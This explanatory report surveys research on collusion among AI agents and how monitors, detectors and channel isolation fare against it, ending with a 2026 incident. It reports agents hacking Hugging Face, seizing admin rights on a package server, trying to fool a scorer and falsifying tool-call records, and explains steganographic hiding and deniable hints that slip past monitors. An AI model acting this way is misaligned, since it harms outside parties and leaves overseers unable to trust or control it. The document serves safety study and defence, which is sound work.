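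This intervention was artificial and may have separated the reasoning from the behaviour more than ordinary training would. The main experiments also used a small model with 7 billion parameters. When the researchers explicitly told agents to collude, the agents' reasoning did reveal it. A model rated the likelihood of collusion at 6.35 out of 10 on average for these agents, compared with 3.42 for agents told only to maximise profit. A monitor should therefore take incriminating reasoning seriously but not treat innocent reasoning as proof that nothing is wrong. The same applies to detectors that look for collusion in agents' messages to each other.

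### When a model reviews its own action

Instead of using a separate monitor, a developer can ask the agent after it finishes whether its action was safe. This is simple, and it can take less compute because the model has already processed the conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether having the agent judge its own action makes the review less reliable.

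Ten models rated actions under different conditions. In the baseline, the action appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In the second condition, it appeared in the model's own previous turn, followed by a request to rate it. In the third, the model produced the action and the rating in a single response. The tasks included fixing software bugs, writing code in files that contained planted instructions, and handling email.

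The researchers could test which bug fixes worked. They measured the quality of the ratings with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working fix gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one. A perfect reviewer scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

| Where the model's own fix appeared | AUROC |
|---|---|
| In a new conversation | 0.99 |
| In the model's previous turn | 0.92 |
| In the same response as the rating | 0.89 |

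The model ranked the two fixes wrongly in about 1% of pairs when it rated them in a new conversation, and in about 11% when it rated a fix in the same response. Most of the leniency was toward faulty fixes, so the reviews became less reliable where they were most needed.

The bias also affected safety judgements. In one setting, it made a monitor five times more likely to approve insecure code that a model had written because of planted instructions. In the email task, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals this large were uncommon, but five to ten times more common than reversals in the other direction. Giving the model more room to reason did not consistently help.

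Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code, or that another model had, usually changed the average rating by less than half a point out of ten. Removing the author's name from what a monitor reads would therefore do little to reduce this bias, but moving the action to a new conversation largely avoids it.

The bias was usually much weaker when the action placed in the monitor's previous turn came from another model. Developers often test a monitor on a fixed set of actions from other models. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the monitor, such a test gave an AUROC of 0.99 even when the action appeared in the monitor's own turn, so developers would have had no warning of the drop to 0.89 in use.

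Khullar and colleagues think it very unlikely that these models were deliberately protecting themselves. The result still resembles collusion, because the reviewer approves things it would otherwise flag. Their tasks were short, so it is unclear how large the effect would be after hours of work. For the office agent, a cautious design would send each proposed payment to the monitor in a new conversation, even if the monitor and the planner are the same model.

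### Disguising who wrote the text

A new conversation may not be enough if the monitor can recognise its own writing. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, studied a related bias called self-preference, where a model comparing two answers favours its own. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long texts and gave their reasons. Each model then judged pairs of answers, one right and one wrong. The three larger models favoured their own wrong answers. DeepSeek-V3, for example, chose its own answer over another model's in 73% of comparisons, but its answer was right in 66%.

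Mahbub and Feng tried to make judges' own answers harder for them to recognise by replacing two words in each answer with synonyms. The judges then recognised their own answers less often and were less likely to prefer them when the answers were wrong. In a check of 500 examples, people rated the original and edited answers as equally good. Restyling code without changing what it did had a similar effect.

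The researchers then had the judge paraphrase its competitor's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. The bias increased, although they had expected it to fall further. Without differences in style, the judge could still recognise and prefer the answer it agreed with.

Rewording can therefore hide an author's style but not a shared belief. If the office's planner and monitor use the same model and both mistake quotations for invoices, replacing a few words in the planner's message won't make the monitor notice the mistake, but a monitor based on a different model might notice it.

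Part of the measured bias may be unrelated to authorship, because a model that gets a question wrong may also prefer another model's wrong answer to that question. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reports that on one set of maths problems, a corrected baseline reduced measured self-preference by 59% to 85% for four models and eliminated it for a fifth. The remaining bias was statistically significant for three of the five. These results concern choices between answers, so they don't undermine Khullar and colleagues' finding that the same action gets a different rating depending on where it appears.

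### Telling the agent about the monitor

Telling an agent that someone is watching might deter it from misbehaving, or it might prompt it to hide what it does. The pricing experiments tested this with two agents that set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. The researchers measured collusion by how far average profit rose above the competitive level:

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N),

where π is the firms' average profit, π_N their profit under normal competition and π_M their profit if they acted as a single monopoly. A value of 0 means full competition, and 1 means the firms earn as much as a monopoly would. The researchers told some agents that the government was monitoring their behaviour, their thoughts or both.

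| Instruction to the agents | No mention of monitoring | Behaviour monitored | Thoughts monitored | Both monitored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 0.442 | 0.278 | 0.439 | 0.278 |
| Maximise profit, with a hint that cooperation pays | 0.323 | 0.372 | 0.621 | 0.318 |
| Maximise profit by colluding | 0.611 | 0.599 | 0.525 | 0.593 |

Collusion fell in seven of the nine comparisons, but mostly by amounts that could be due to chance. The largest change was an increase, from 0.323 to 0.621, when agents with a hint to cooperate learned that someone was monitoring their thoughts. It was also the only change where the two values' 95% intervals didn't overlap. The agents' reasoning looked no more collusive than before, so a monitor reading it would not have detected the increase.

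The experiments don't explain this increase, and a larger model may not respond the same way. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 priced competitively when told to avoid collusion, while the small model, given the same instruction, set prices so high that the firms lost profit too. Also, nobody punished agents that colluded despite the warnings.

*Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents* gives a clearer reason for caution. It reports that agents are substantially harder for a monitor to catch when they know about it. Still, it can help for the monitor to question the agent. In *Interactive Monitoring*, Shan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents an ordinary task and an unwanted side task, and told them to expect live oversight. The agents completed the side task in 46.0% of runs when they were asked no questions, but in only 20.7% when a monitor asked about what they had just done, even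 though it couldn't block anything.

The monitor's questions also helped models reviewing the transcript afterwards identify the agents with a side task. The agents' answers added no consistent benefit, which fits Anthropic's decision to keep the agent's explanations from its classifier. When the monitor asked often, however, agents without a side task seemed to do somewhat worse at their ordinary work. Shan and colleagues therefore also tested a more selective monitor, which still reduced completion of the side task.

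### Whether a monitor should depend on secrecy

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principle of open design is a reason not to rely on keeping a monitor secret, even if agents that know about the monitor are harder to catch. Under this principle, a protection mechanism should not depend on attackers' ignorance of how it works, because a widely used design is hard to keep secret. It should depend on something smaller that is easier to protect and replace, such as a password.

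Secrecy is especially hard to maintain with language models, which may read about a monitor in their training data or on the web. Anthropic has published what its classifier reads and how often it fails, and users can display its default rules. The agent also learns about the monitor each time it blocks an action. A bare refusal carries at most one bit, while a written reason can carry much more. If the software only named one of 20 rules, each reason would carry about log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits. An honest agent would then learn less about how to correct its mistake, but an agent with an unintended goal would also learn less about how the monitor decides.

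The office's payment limit would work even if the planner knew the exact amount, because the bank enforces it whatever the planner writes. A monitor that looks for suspicious wording is more vulnerable, since the planner can change its wording without changing the payment. Developers should therefore test a monitor against agents that know how it works, and assume that its miss rate in use could be closer to the rate in that test than to the rate against agents that don't know.

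Test cases are still worth keeping secret. Apollo's withheld attacks were useful because Anthropic couldn't adjust the classifier to fit them. The pricing researchers similarly recommend keeping certification tests off the public internet and replacing them often. Leaked test cases are much easier to replace than a monitor's whole design.

A firm can also publish a rule but keep its random choices secret. Suppose it announces that a person will check 5% of all payments in detail, chosen at random after the planner has submitted them. If the planner makes 20 bad payments, and the person recognises any bad payment they check, the chance of catching at least one is

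1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Checking 10% would raise this to 88%. The planner can know the rule and the percentage without being able to predict which payments the person will check. These checks work best against harm that builds up over many payments, because a single large theft would still have a 90% chance of going unchecked.

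## Whether cutting communication stops agents from colluding

Random checks only work if the person or monitor doing the checking isn't helping the planner. Designers often try to prevent such help by keeping components from communicating. The argument for this has three premises:

1. To collude, components must coordinate what they do.
2. To coordinate, they must communicate.
3. Designers can find and close every channel they could use.

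Isolated components can't collude if collusion requires coordination, coordination requires communication, and designers can close every channel. The first condition follows almost from the definition, since collusion is a form of cooperation. Experiments can help test the other two.

### Coordination without messages

Suppose two people each pick a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if they match. Random guessing succeeds 1% of the time, but people do much better, because many pick 1, 50 or 100. Game theorists call such obvious choices focal points.

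Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models questions of this kind that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They measured agreement with a coordination index. If n players choose among several options and mⱼ of them choose option j, the index is

CI = Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1)),

which is the probability that two randomly chosen players picked the same option. For example, if seven of ten players choose one option and three choose another, CI = (42 + 6)/90 ≈ 53%. With four options, random guessing would give about 25%.

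When asked to coordinate, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious answer often depended on culture. Models from the same family agreed more often than a mixed group. More reasoning didn't help. One model wrote increasingly elaborate arguments and then picked whichever option came first in a shuffled list.

Copies of the same model have a further advantage, because each can predict the other's choice from what it would choose itself. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 13 models play one-round games against copies of themselves. The copies were told that the other player was the same model, but they shared no messages or memory. A score of 0 meant the joint payoff of the game's worst symmetric Nash equilibrium (a set of choices from which neither player gains by deviating alone),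 and a score of 1 meant the best possible joint payoff.

Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of the seven kinds of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in four kinds and 0.47 to 0.60 in the other three, including the prisoner's dilemma. In that game each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, so a positive score means that the copies gave up individual gain for joint gain, as members of a cartel have to do.

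Several smaller models did badly when the players had to choose different actions, because identical reasoning led both copies to the same one. Most of the smaller models also fell below the equilibrium in games between teams of two or three agents with three possible actions. Sinishaw and colleagues left the two strongest models out of the team games because of the cost, so this weakness may not extend to them. They also didn't test models against different models, so some of the success could come from a general willingness to cooperate.

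The office agent's planner and monitor wouldn't need to work out who does what, because their prompts already assign the roles. If they are copies of one model and both conclude that the firm mainly wants invoices paid quickly, the monitor may approve whatever the planner proposes, even if the two never communicate.

Shared incentives can have a similar effect. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) cites a 2020 simulation in which simple learning programs set prices for competing firms. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price without exchanging messages. However, they could see each other's past prices, which gave them a channel that a ban on messages would leave open. A market can't work without visible prices.

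Agents can also bring a convention from training. Many cooperative tasks have several equally good solutions, just as driving on the left works as well as driving on the right if everyone does the same. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, points out that training settles on one of these solutions partly by chance, and that an observer who can't rerun the training generally can't predict which. If two agents learned a convention together, closing the channel between them afterwards is too late to prevent it.

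Agents can therefore sometimes coordinate without communicating, but only on a general policy, such as leniency. They can't share facts that only one of them knows. If the planner knows that one of today's invoices is false, a monitor that is willing to help still can't treat that invoice differently unless something in the payment request reveals that it's false.

### Closing every channel

Lampson doubted in 1973 that anyone could find every channel in even a moderately complex system, and the designers of current agent systems agree. *AgenticOS* (2026) proposes an operating system that forbids agents to exchange raw data, but acknowledges that some channels remain. An agent can still signal by varying when or whether it makes a request, how long its output is, and which acceptable wording it uses. The system sends requests in batches at fixed times, pads outputs to fixed sizes and requires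 templates for sensitive ones. These measures narrow the channels but do not close them. Designers can also miss a channel, as OpenAI did when its isolated agents created a message board on shared infrastructure.

Narrowing a channel protects less when the sender can choose what to leak, since a single bit may be enough to release a payment. According to Schroeder de Witt, a limit on leakage also limits the harm only if at least one of these conditions holds:

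- the sender doesn't choose what to send strategically;
- the two parties have too little in common to settle on the same damaging fact;
- the channel's remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of that fact, meaning the average number of bits needed to convey it.

Suppose the damaging fact is whether a supplier is about to go bankrupt, and this is true of 1% of suppliers. Its entropy is

−0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.08 bits per supplier.

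A limit of one bit per supplier would stop an agent from copying the suppliers' full accounts, but it is about 12 times too high to protect this fact. Schroeder de Witt concludes that designers may have to limit the harm directly, as the bank does when it caps the office agent's payments.

### Secret collusion

If a channel has to stay open, a monitor can read what passes through it. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) describes how agents might evade the monitor through secret collusion, in which they hide their communication in messages that look innocent. This technique is called steganography.

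Motwani and colleagues show that ordinary incentives can favour secrecy. Suppose an agent's score is its reward for the task, minus a penalty if someone catches it colluding. Honest work earns 10 points and collusion earns 14, but the penalty is 20.

| Behaviour | Task reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Collusion that the monitor catches | 14 | −20 | −6 |
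| Secret collusion that it misses | 14 | 0 | 14 |

An agent trained to maximise the total would learn to collude secretly, even if nobody had given it a wish to deceive.

A monitor that reads only messages can't detect a perfectly hidden code, however capable the monitor is. A code is perfectly hidden if the messages that carry it have the same probability distribution as the messages an honest agent would send in the same situation. Any suspicion score the monitor computes from a message then has the same distribution for coded and honest messages, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. If the monitor flags 30% of coded messages, it also flags 30% of honest ones.

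If the two distributions differ slightly, the monitor can do slightly better than chance. Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, gives the bound

AUROC ≤ ½ + √(ε/2),

where ε is the relative entropy between the distributions, a standard measure of how much they differ. With ε = 0.02, the best possible monitor reaches 0.6.

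Perfect hiding requires the agents to share a secret that the monitor lacks and to closely control the probabilities of their own words. In 2024, Motwani and colleagues found that models had only limited ability to do this, though GPT-4 was much better than earlier ones. A designer can also have software reword every message before delivering it. This destroys codes that depend on exact wording, but Motwani and colleagues prove that rewording can't remove information carried by the choice of what to say.

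### Finding a partner on a monitored channel

Most experiments on collusion tell the agents who their partner is. In practice, an agent that wants to collude may first have to find a willing partner among others that might report it. *Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues, 2026) tested this in October with a simulated work chat in which three, five or seven agents discussed a payment-software project. Two of the agents had secret instructions to find any others with the same role, but didn't know whether there were any. All the agents and a monitor could read every message. Each of the two could name a suspected partner only once, and they succeeded if they named each other within 15 rounds.

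The table shows how often they succeeded in 30 trials per setting. If both guess at random among N agents, they succeed with probability 1/(N − 1)².

| Model | No advice on strategy: 3 / 5 / 7 agents | Advised to use deniable hints: 3 / 5 / 7 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% / 43% / 37% | 93% / 57% / 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% / 0% / 0% | 90% / 83% / 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0% / 0% / 0% | 43% / 13% / 3% |
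| Random guessing | 25% / 6% / 3% | 25% / 6% / 3% |

Without advice, Claude often held back because it might be detected, and GPT-5.1 mostly waited for the other agent to reveal itself. Advice made a large difference to Claude, so its zeros reflect its choices more than its ability. None of these models was its developer's newest in October, and newer ones may behave differently.

The successful agents put their hints into ordinary discussion of the project, and no honest colleague ever raised an alarm. Kaushik and colleagues set the monitors to flag at most 5% of honest agents. At that setting, nine monitor designs caught between 17% and 45% of Gemini's successful pairings without advice. Letting monitors read the whole conversation afterwards didn't reliably help. Monitors given a description of the strategies seen in other trials caught between 27% and 54%.

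A simpler game helps to explain why a monitor might not act. One agent sends a message to a known accomplice, and both then decide whether to take points from a third. A monitor reads the message and can fine the sender. Let E be how strongly the message suggests a joint theft. If the accomplice joins in when E reaches θ_C, and the monitor imposes a serious fine only when it reaches the higher level θ_D, then any message with

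θ_C ≤ E < θ_D

recruits the accomplice without a serious fine. When the sender used vague messages, the monitors' reasoning identified them as attempts to collude in 81% to 99% of cases. Monitors that held back did so because the message had an innocent interpretation. The accomplices needed less certainty, and correctly understood the hint in 74% to 83% of cases.

This suggests that a monitor should have milder options than punishment. The office monitor could hold a doubtful payment for Ana to review, which needs much less evidence than shutting the planner down. In the work chat, however, milder options alone wouldn't have solved the problem, because the monitors' suspicion scores barely separated Gemini's secret partners from honest agents (AUROC 0.52 to 0.70).

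### Comparing the partner with an outsider

Denamganaï looks for evidence of collusion in how the recipient reacts, since the messages themselves may contain none. If a message carries a code in its wording, paraphrasing it should change what the intended partner does but not what an outsider does.

In Denamganaï's test, published in October, three sellers and three buyers traded in a simulated market for ten hours. In some markets, two of the sellers had a private code in which a simple feature of the first seller's message signaled whether the second should lower its price. Afterwards, software replayed the second seller's recorded prompts with the message reworded. It did the same with an outsider, a fresh copy of the same model without the second seller's private instructions and notes.

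For each listener, the test compares the distribution of its actions after the original message, p, with the distribution after the reworded one, q:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|.

This measure is 0 if the rewording never changes the action and 1 if it always does. The result is the partner's average minus the outsider's, corrected for random variation. A second model also read all the sellers' messages and judged whether there was collusion in each market.

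| Market | Partner minus outsider (95% interval) | Markets the message reader flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | 9 of 10 |
| Shared reward, neutral messages | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) | 10 of 10 |
| Shared reward, openly stated intention | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.00) | 10 of 10 |
| Shared reward, hidden code | 0.59 (0.41 to 0.75) | 6 of 10 |

The message reader flagged nearly every market because other sellers talked openly about minimum prices, and it never identified the colluding pair. When it read only the messages from the seller sending the code, it flagged no markets. The replay test clearly detected the code, and running it requires only recorded prompts and a way to rerun the model.

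However, the test can miss a lot of collusion. It detects the use of a private channel, so it misses two sellers that collude only because they share a reward. It also misses codes that depend on what a message says, so it would probably miss many of the hints in Kaushik and colleagues' work chat. If the code were a convention in the model's weights, the outsider would have it too, and the difference would shrink. Denamganaï also wrote the coded messages in advance, and the agents had no information about the test.

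### Detectors that read a model's activations

Developers who run their own models can look for collusion in the activations, the numbers a model computes internally. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this called NARCBench. It has 50 scenarios in which a committee discusses a decision and some members may secretly work together, six other types of task, and a card game in which colluders signal covertly. The researchers trained simple classifiers on activations from the committee discussions and applied them to the other tasks. On the card game, the best method for each of four models had an AUROC of at least 0.99.

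The detectors transferred only partly to settings where agents colluded without being told to. In one such setting, the agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes, so reading the transcripts would have revealed little.

In November, *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) reported that every colluder in NARCBench had an instruction to collude and no honest agent did. A detector could therefore get the high scores by recognising the instruction, without learning anything about the agent's decision. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction and refused. They also scored each discussion before the committee voted, because a detector that sees the votes can check who voted for the colluders' option.

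| Detector | Attempts caught at 1% false alarms | AUROC, colluders against refusers | The same, with the instruction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NARCBench's method | 6% | 0.46 | not reported |
| Also trained on refusers | 86% | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Trained on agents' own choices | 45% | 0.93 | 0.73 |

NARCBench's method couldn't distinguish agents that colluded from agents that refused. Training on refusers seemed to solve the problem, but most of the improvement disappeared when Mohsin and Rahman removed from the model's input both the instruction and the sentence telling refusers that they had declined.

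In the test of the detector in the last row, all the agents had identical prompts and each decided whether to join, so the detector couldn't succeed by recognising the instruction. It caught 19% of attempts at first, and 45% after its training included more kinds of honest agents. Adding more examples of agents that joined didn't help.

If agents try to collude in 100 of 100,000 decisions, this detector would catch 45 attempts and raise about 1,000 false alarms. It still does much better than reading the discussion. In 57% of attempts, no colluder publicly argued for the group's preferred option before the vote. The best detector Mohsin and Rahman could build using agents' public positions caught 5% of all attempts.

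They also trained a collusive goal into some agents' weights, without mentioning it in any prompt. The 86% detector separated runs with the goal from runs without it almost perfectly (AUROC 0.995), so it responds to more than instructions. But at its original alarm threshold, it also flagged 21% to 28% of the runs without the goal. The 45% detector raised no false alarms in this test, but it caught only 14% of the runs with the goal.

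A detector that mainly recognises instructions can still be useful when the operator doesn't know the instructions are there, for example after an attacker has planted one in an email. But it doesn't replace reading messages. On a set of episodes in which agents colluded openly, the activation detector did no better than chance, while a simple word-counting program had an AUROC of 0.89.

### How reward hacks spread between coding agents

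Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from each other without any agreement. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small coding models with a flawed test program until the models learned to make it report a pass for code that didn't work. The researchers then let these models share work with 14 others without this training.

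The table shows how often five of those models produced such a hack themselves after working with one of the small models. In the first column, they read ten programs the small model had written for other tasks. The second column covers only tasks they failed at first, where they also saw the test program's error messages and tried again. In the third column, they followed the small model's written plans and again received test results, and the small model could revise the plan.

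| Receiving model | Programs | Programs and test feedback | Plans and test feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 17.9% | 10.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 80.6% | 19.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 44.4% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 19.2% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 24.9% | not tested |

The hack had to reach the other model, either in working code or in a plan that described it. When the planner hadn't learned to cheat, hacks appeared in at most 1% of tasks. A shared memory of earlier programs and their test results was enough for some models. For GPT-5.5, examples alone had almost no effect, and hacks appeared only after failed attempts. None of the models needed a private channel, a shared goal or a message proposing to cheat.

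Hacks could also continue to spread after the original model had left. Suppose each agent reads k programs that passed the test. Let θ₁ be the probability that it produces a hack when exactly one of them contains one, and u₀ the probability that it passes when none does. If only a small share x of the passing programs are hacks, the share among the next agent's passing programs is approximately

x′ = R × x, where R = kθ₁ / u₀.

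With k = 5, θ₁ = 0.1 and u₀ = 0.4, R is 1.25 and the hacks multiply. If the agents are better at the task, so that u₀ is 0.8, R falls to about 0.63 and the hacks die out because honest solutions displace them. In the experiments, hacks spread furthest on hard tasks. In one chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, the comments justifying the hack also became more common and more persuasive from one agent to the next.

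Closing channels would work well here, because the hack can spread only through text that designers can identify. Instead of stopping all sharing, they could keep a program out of shared memory until it passes a stricter test that the agents can't influence. Hu and colleagues also found that separate reviewers blocked most hacks, but that most reviewers let more through when they could see that a program had passed the flawed test. Hiding that result makes a reviewer's judgement more independent. Some reviewers also rejected working programs.

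### Penalties, different models and rotation

Human institutions rarely rely on cutting communication alone to prevent collusion. Idowu and colleagues describe five kinds of measure that could be adapted for AI agents: penalties, rewards for reporting, monitoring and audits, changes to the rules of interaction, and governance. Most of their proposals for agents are untested.

Penalties worked in one simple case, a cited simulation in which collusion among price-setting programs fell towards zero as the penalty for unusually high prices increased. That penalty depended on the price, which the programs couldn't hide. When collusion has to be detected before it can be penalized, the penalty's effect depends on how often detection succeeds. In the earlier example, agents gained 4 extra points by colluding and lost 20 if caught, so secret collusion raises their average score as long as the chance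 of getting caught is below 4/20 = 20%. A detector that catches 45% of attempts would make collusion lower their score on average. But training against a detector can teach agents to evade it, as the tampering agents in Uesato and colleagues' experiment learned to do.

Competition authorities also exempt the first cartel member that confesses from punishment. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion this way in 2016. A similar reward for AI agents could encourage false reports. An agent may also not recognize what it is doing as collusion, and so have nothing to report. Idowu and colleagues add that restricting communication can make it harder for agents to report each other.

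Authorities sometimes remove only the information that helps a cartel. In a container shipping case, the European Commission had companies stop announcing price increases they weren't committed to. Designers of agent systems could similarly delay or combine feedback about other agents' actions, so colluders can't easily check whether their partners are keeping an agreement.

Using different models for different roles can help prevent coordination that needs no messages. Idowu and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which more agents and more varied algorithms reduced collusion, which fits Aharon and colleagues' finding that models from one family agree more often. Using a different model as the reviewer also avoids the leniency a model can show towards its own work. But models from different developers still share many focal points, and Hu and colleagues' small models passed their hacks to models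 from several other companies. In each of Kaushik and colleagues' chats, all the agents used the same model, so it remains unclear how well different models could find each other.

Rotation makes it harder for a partnership to last. Suppose the office has three monitor models, and one of them shares a convention with the planner and approves its bad payments, while the other two catch them all. If the firm picks one monitor permanently, there is a one in three chance that five bad payments all go through. If it draws a monitor at random for each payment, the chance is

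(1/3)⁵ ≈ 0.4%.

As with random checks, the firm has to make the draw after the planner submits the payment. Even then, a single large payment has a one in three chance of getting through. Rotation also helps much less if all three monitors come from the same base model, because they may all have learned the same convention.

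## The 2026 cases in which isolated agents found ways to communicate

In nearly all the experiments on collusion, researchers built the setting and usually chose the agents' channels too. In 2026, OpenAI's agents found channels that nobody had planned for them. One group used a server that supplied software to the agents' sandboxes, and many agents in that group later attacked another company. Another group used a public website.

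### A shared package server

OpenAI runs its agents' programs in separate sandboxes, often without internet access. The agents still have to install software, so OpenAI let the sandboxes download packages (ready-made software) from an internal server. According to OpenAI's August technical report, many sandboxes shared one credential for this server. This was ambient authority, since the credential worked for any program in any of those sandboxes.

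On 12 May, an agent in training needed a file it could not reach. It left a note on the server that read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!", and other agents began to find such notes the next day. The shared credential let agents store files as well as download them, so they didn't have to get past any barrier.

METR and the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research sent three investigators to OpenAI for a total of six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), explains that the server's software does not keep its users' activity separate. Agents could therefore notice each other's downloads before any of them tried to communicate. This kind of sharing goes against Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least common mechanism.

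Agents later used the server to reach the internet, and in late June they gained administrator rights on it. On 4 July their heavy use crashed it. OpenAI rebuilt the server, which erased the messages, and withdrew the shared credential from new work. Within a day of OpenAI restarting its hacking tests on 7 July, agents had a new message board on the rebuilt server, which they could use with only the permissions for installing software.

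The tests came from ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each, an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve secret text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. By 13 July, about 1,200 of them had used the main message board, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

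The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running, for reasons the investigators could not establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems only on 19 July and connected it to the attack a day later.

### Which agents took part

Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). Some probably have no solution, since ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from these 198. An unsolved task was therefore about

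(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved.

Participation also rose with reasoning effort, the amount of reasoning OpenAI allowed an agent. The increase could come from longer running times rather than a greater willingness to collude. An agent that works for days has more time to come across the board than one that stops after an hour, and is also more likely to run out of legitimate ideas.

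Most of the agents that OpenAI launched never used the board. The investigators' transcripts came only from agents that used the board or that OpenAI had linked to the attack, so they can't show whether the others failed to find the board, didn't need it or chose to ignore it.

### What communication added

Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that agents of similar ability would probably not have reached alone, even if they ran for a very long time. Most of these milestones were part of an effort to fool the scorer. For example, agents built easier versions of many of the programs they were supposed to break into, though the investigators never saw them successfully substitute one for the original.

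The board let work continue after an agent had stopped. The agent that started the board handed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The new agent became a coordinator and, while active, sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that could be traced to this coordinator.

Agents could also learn from experiments that didn't help the agent running them. An agent stops running when it submits its work, so it normally can't observe how the scorer handles the submission. Some agents arranged for information about the scorer to reach the board after they had stopped. Others volunteered for tests that were likely to crash their runs.

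A lone agent has no reason to do this, but a group might. Suppose one of 1,200 agents gives up a guaranteed pass, and what the others learn raises each one's chance of passing by 0.1 percentage points. The group loses one pass and gains about 1.2 expected passes (1,199 × 0.001). Many volunteers also thought they had already lost their own chance of passing, which made the sacrifice smaller.

Agents on the board often shared discoveries that did nothing for their own task, and many wrote in their reasoning about helping their "peers" or the "collective". In the example by Motwani and colleagues, by contrast, an agent colludes because it earns more points by doing so. A designer who checks only whether each agent would gain from colluding could miss this kind of sharing.

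Messages also changed what agents were willing to do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that had decided not to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead. After one agent found a way to read data from Hugging Face's servers and another reproduced it, hundreds of others left their own projects to join in. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in this period took part.

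Communication occasionally restrained the agents. One agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset and asked the other agents on the board for consent. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first agent dropped it. A few agents read the board, called the attack unethical and declined to join. But Wijk and colleagues found that ethical objections rarely changed what agents did.

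The judgement that single agents could not have done as much is well informed, but it is based only on transcripts, because nobody ran the same agents without a board. The agents also wasted a lot of effort. They overwrote each other's files, accidentally impersonated each other and drew confident conclusions from a handful of observations. The investigators warn that the AI agents they used to analyse the transcripts may have exaggerated how impressive the coordination was.

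### Trying to fool a check that did not exist

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything. They could have submitted these flags for full marks. However, some had read the published ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how an agent got its flag. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI's version had no such check.

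The agents therefore spent days trying to fool a scorer that would have accepted their answers. They carried out the attack mainly to search Hugging Face's data for information about how the scorer worked. The investigators had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 of them as seeking the scorer's code, information about the scorer or access to it, though the investigators didn't check these labels in detail.

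These agents could go looking for the hidden scorer, so hiding it had a drawback that did not appear in the experiments with hidden tests. Showing them the scorer would not have solved the problem either, because they would have submitted the flags at once and OpenAI would have recorded passes on tasks that nobody had solved.

### Altered records

The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so many wanted to alter what the transcripts showed. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied were clearly interested in doing so. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7%), an agent falsified part of the record of its tool calls. In one test, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST" instead.

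All the altered records they found were small, obvious tests like this one, but they could not rule out subtler cases.

OpenAI states that it observed attempts to manipulate these records, but that none affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. This seems to conflict with the investigators' finding of false entries in transcripts that OpenAI had given them. The two reports came out on the same day, and the investigators had not seen OpenAI's in advance. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors read a different record, or if OpenAI means only that no agent changed an entry after it was written.

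| Record | What the investigators or OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Log files inside the sandbox | agents edited them, without affecting the transcripts |
| New tool-call records in the transcripts | false in places in at least 96 transcripts |
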